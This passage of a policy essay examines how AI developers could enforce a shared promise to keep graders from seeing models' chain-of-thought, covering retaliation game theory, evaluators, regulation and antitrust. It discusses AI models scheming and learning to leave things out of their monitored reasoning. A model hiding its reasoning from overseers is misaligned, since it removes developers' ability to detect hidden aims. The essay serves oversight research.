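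The utilities also agreed more about the danger than AI developers do. Three Mile Island had shown that a reactor could melt down, and inspectors could look for known causes such as poor maintenance or badly trained operators. The evidence on scheming is much less clear, which would make it harder to inspect a developer or set an insurance premium.

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC, whose permission a company needs to operate a reactor. Trade is more like AI, because the WTO can authorise a penalty but leaves the injured country to impose it. A careful developer could be in much the same position as Ecuador, with a good complaint but no safe way to punish a more powerful rival.

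INPO's recent difficulties suggest that even nuclear companies may not volunteer for inspection indefinitely. Camacho looked at nine companies in a government programme to test new types of reactor and found only one that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. One start-up said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these companies have not yet built a reactor, so they have seen few of the benefits of membership and may regard it as more red tape. The NRC also plans to reduce its own inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong.

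## What could developers threaten instead?

Like Ecuador in its dispute with the EU, developer A needs a penalty that falls mainly on the other side. A must be able to tolerate the penalty's effects on itself, and B must dislike the penalty enough to keep the safety practice. A must also be able to impose it legally and soon enough to matter.

### Answering with speed

A could keep its graders away from its models' reasoning and respond to B's defection by releasing its models sooner. This is easiest if the agreement also covers release dates. Suppose A and B have promised to test each finished model for two months before selling it. If B then breaks its promise about graders, A could cut its own testing to one month.

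In the payoff game, with own risk set at 6, A scored −8 by tolerating B's defection and −9 by dropping the practice too. Suppose releasing early wins back 2 of the 3 units of business that A lost, and A's less thoroughly tested models add 0.5 to the danger each developer faces. A then scores −6.5, so it would carry out a threat to release early.

The response takes 2.5 from B. If B estimates its own risk at 4, defecting was worth only 1, so B ends up worse off than if it had kept its promise. But if B estimates its own risk at 1, defecting was worth 4, so B is still 1.5 better off in every round. The threat is credible, but it doesn't deter a developer that is sceptical of the risk, which is the kind A most needs to deter.

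A would gain from releasing early even if B had kept its promise, so the promise about testing must also be backed by a threat. Retaliation in kind works here much as it does in arms control, if the added danger is small. That is uncertain, because a month less of testing gives A less chance of noticing a hidden aim in its model.

### Smaller retaliation

A could also threaten a smaller version of the original punishment, such as letting graders read the reasoning in a tenth of its training environments. If every gain and loss shrinks in proportion, A still loses by retaliating, though 0.1 instead of 1, and B suffers only a tenth as much. Retaliating only briefly can help more, because A may gain more from bringing B back into compliance than it loses during the punishment.

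In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave another reason to prefer small threats. Someone who can split a large threat into a series of smaller ones can carry out the first few to show that they mean the rest. A might accept several losses of 0.1 to convince B that more will follow. But the danger may not shrink in proportion to the threat. A model that learns during a tenth of its training to leave something out of its reasoning might leave it out everywhere.

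### Binding oneself in advance

Schelling also argued that a party can strengthen its position by giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and its enemy knows this. A could sign a contract that requires it to pay a third party $500 million if it doesn't retaliate against a breach. Or it could delegate the decision to someone with no qualms about retaliating, such as its head of sales.

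If the device works, A never has to retaliate and its models stay as safe as before. If it fails, A has committed itself to training a model that its own researchers consider dangerous, possibly because of a false accusation against B. For example, a rival with an automatic response might have treated Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning as a betrayal. B might also have its own device, which A's retaliation would trigger as a new breach.

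Even rare mistakes accumulate over time. Suppose A has a 2% chance each quarter of wrongly concluding that B has defected. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%. If B has the same kind of device and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, the chance that at least one of them retaliates when the other has not defected is about 55%.

Nuclear forces have come close to this kind of error. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automatic response would have left no room for his judgment. A could leave room for judgment by requiring an investigation before it retaliates, but B knows that A could then always find the evidence insufficient. It would be safer for A to bind itself to a penalty it would regret less if it were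 mistaken.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also described the "threat that leaves something to chance". Others may not believe a government that threatens to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited dispute. It can more plausibly threaten to do something that might lead to a war nobody chose. Developer A could similarly threaten to stop checking whether its training environments leak reasoning to the graders, in which case some probably would.

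This works poorly for AI. In a nuclear crisis, both governments can see the danger growing, and either can reduce it by backing down. A's leaks, however, might create flaws that nobody sees and that remain after B has apologised. The threat also won't frighten B if B thinks scheming is unlikely.

Even if A does nothing to create doubt, B can't be sure that A will keep the practice. If A loses enough customers, its board might drop the practice whatever its safety researchers advise.

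### Publishing the breach

A can publish what B did without changing its own models. The main danger for A is legal. In the story, A learned about the breach from a former B engineer, who presumably still owes B confidentiality, and B could sue both of them over its trade secrets. American law protects people who report a suspected legal violation in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but that protection doesn't cover telling a competitor, so the engineer would have been safer going to a regulator.

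Researchers at rival companies have publicly criticised each other over safety. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called this "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". xAI published a report the following month, though it may have been planning to anyway. Anyone could see that the report was missing, but B's choice of grader is harder to see.

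People inside a company may also be afraid to speak to outsiders. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

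Publicity also hurts B only if somebody cares. Customers who like B's better model may not mind how B graded it, and investors seem to have reacted little to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Publicity would probably hurt B more if B were about to sell shares or needed a government's approval.

### Withholding research, models and computing power

A could stop sharing information with B. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details of how it works are public. If A withheld a method for detecting scheming, B might train a more dangerous model, and A would bear some of the harm. Withholding a warning about an attack on B's systems would also endanger B's customers. A would do better to withhold research that helps B commercially,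 but competitors already share little of that. No developer seems to have publicly withheld safety research to punish a rival.

Refusing access to models is more practical, and developers have done it, though mostly for other reasons. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. The motive was therefore commercial, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

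Anthropic has also used selective access for security work. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, a consortium that used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Its members got access to a version of Mythos that the public could not use. A group like this could expel a member that broke a safety agreement. But B develops its own models, so it would mind losing access only if A's model could do something that B's couldn't.

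Governments can cut off access much more thoroughly. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing Anthropic to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The government was responding to what the models could do and did not need a rival's consent.

Losing computing power would hurt B far more than losing access to a rival's model. Most developers have little to withhold, though Google has rented computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A supplier that cut off a customer would lose revenue and might break a contract. It may also own part of the company it is punishing. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to aicentral, so Amazon would lose a lot of money by damaging Anthropic.

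### Who should do the punishing?

All these penalties require A to both make the accusation and judge it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares punishment by the wronged party with punishment by an outside institution. It extends the earlier race model, in which unsafe teams move faster but risk a disaster.

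In the extended model, two teams can promise each other to work safely in every round. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and only a team that has promised can be punished for unsafe work. The wronged team punishes the cheat by giving up some of its own speed to slow the cheat down, rather than by becoming unsafe itself. The cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the punisher's falls from 1 to 0.7 in one version of the punishment and to 0 in another.

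A team can follow one of five strategies:

- promise and keep the promise, but never punish;
- promise, keep the promise and punish cheats;
- promise and cheat;
- refuse to promise but work safely anyway;
- refuse to promise and work unsafely.

Teams that follow either of the first two strategies work unsafely if the other team refuses to promise. As in the earlier model, the simulated teams tend to copy successful strategies.

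Most teams refused to promise and worked unsafely when the chance of disaster was low, while most worked safely without a promise when it was high. Promises mattered in the middle range, where most teams in the earlier model had worked unsafely. In the lower part of that range, the teams that did best promised to work safely and punished those that broke the same promise. Punishment worked less well when it did more harm to the punisher, and some promise-breakers then survived.

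Han and colleagues also simulated punishing any unsafe team, with no promises involved. When punishing required little sacrifice from the punisher, it suppressed unsafe work even where the risk was so low that all the teams would have gained from working unsafely. When it required a large sacrifice, a lot of unsafe work remained at intermediate levels of risk. Voluntary promises improved the outcome in both cases. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing, although a weaker penalty led to more unsafe work at intermediate risk.

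The model understates how hard the institution's job would be. It assumes the institution always punishes the right team, and it omits the institution's own costs. It also assumes cheating is visible after each round, whereas A learned about B's new grader only by luck. The model still leaves out shared risk, so it treats unsafe work as desirable for society whenever the chance of disaster is below one in three, a threshold that people outside the industry would not accept for a catastrophe.

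The model supports one part of A's search, since it favours a penalty that does little harm to the punisher and falls only on those who broke a promise. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as one possibility, which requires somebody to find out about the cheating.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have a regulator's powers, embedded evaluators can mostly just report what they find.

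Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay Accenture for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

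METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks more independent. METR has office space, laptops and access to internal tools, according to Elbadil's Arabic-language report *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove specific information but can't veto its conclusions, and METR can tell readers that something is missing.

Such requests can still matter. In separate work published in November, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

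OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

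Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. A and B would need a simpler check, such as whether a grader received the model's reasoning. An evaluator who can read the training code and logs can check this without having to decide whether the model is scheming. Reading them would also help to separate accidents from deliberate breaches. But neither company has said that it would tell a rival about a breach or pay a penalty for one.

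### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could in principle give developers a shared set of promises to enforce, but its wording is weak. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The accord ends more firmly, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

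The accord originally had no deadlines, but CNA (2026) reported that its signatories accepted some on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each was to have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

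These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But nobody announced a penalty for missing them, and each company can apparently set its own minimum standards. The controls concern a model's alignment and whether it gets into systems unexpectedly, so unless the companies choose to include training practices, B could satisfy its auditor while letting its graders read everything.

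### When breaking a promise is illegal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against companies that deceive them. If B tells the public that its graders never see its models' reasoning but secretly shows it to them, the FTC could argue that B misled its customers about something that mattered to them. It suits A's purpose that A would run much less legal risk by retaliating openly, because it would be telling customers that it had stopped hiding the reasoning from its graders.

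It is less clear how willing the FTC would be to act. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that the agency has cut back its enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. A claim about training methods would be an unusual case. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents in its current inquiry into AI companies.

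California holds developers to their promises more directly. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

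Such a law could stop A from retaliating in kind. If A's framework promises to hide its models' reasoning from graders, A would break the law by quietly letting graders read it. But a California developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Its framework could also promise from the start to follow the practice only while B does. The law would then permit the retaliation and mainly ensure that it was public.

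The European Union gives developers less freedom, because its AI Act requires those with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their competitors do. Many show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires them to adopt a safety framework, share it with the EU's AI Office and assess the risk of losing control of a model. It also lists ways of keeping a model's chain of thought transparent as an example of a newer safeguard. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

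The EU rules don't specifically forbid graders from reading reasoning. A could try to argue that its other safeguards were enough, but B's defection would be a poor excuse. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The EU fine might deter B as well, and A could expose B to it with little effort by making a complaint. But A would need evidence, and it would have to expect regulators to examine its own training too.

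### The trouble with punishing together

B would find it much harder to ignore a penalty from all its competitors than one from A alone. But joint penalties may be illegal under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A company acting independently can generally choose whom it deals with, unless it is trying to create or protect a monopoly, but a group of competitors has much less freedom. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers argued that the copying was wrong, but the Court held that this did not justify the boycott.

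Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output. He points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Safety may not be an accepted defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

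A and B's agreement is probably less exposed to an antitrust challenge than a pause, because it concerns how they train their models and both can keep releasing models whenever they like. A court might see it as a technical standard and apply the rule of reason. The promise to test for two months before release would be riskier, and so would a joint refusal to sell to B. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be more defensible, but even those could resemble an agreement between competitors if one company's failure restricted another.

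*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which puts some joint research under the rule of reason, to cover temporary limits on output for safety reasons. It could also create an antitrust exemption like the one for sharing information about cyber threats. Without a new law, the Department of Justice and the FTC could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can already ask the department to review a specific plan before they adopt it. A law could also require the safety measure itself, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring.

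Officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that existing law leaves room for work on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. They may be right about discussions, but the existing policy on sharing information about cyber threats doesn't cover a joint punishment.

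FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want to protect themselves from competition. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary by aicentral, applies the argument to the White House accord. The signatories already have safety teams and board oversight, so if Congress turned the accord into law, the expense would fall mainly on companies without them.

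This objection is weaker against a rule about graders than against one that requires auditors and board committees. A small developer could probably keep graders away from its models' reasoning without hiring many people, though it might miss out on a better model like the one B obtained. The objection is much stronger against collective penalties. B has its own models and could survive if its rivals refused to sell it theirs. A start-up that builds its products on those models might not survive, so the leading companies could use the same penalty to get rid of a competitor that had never endangered anyone.
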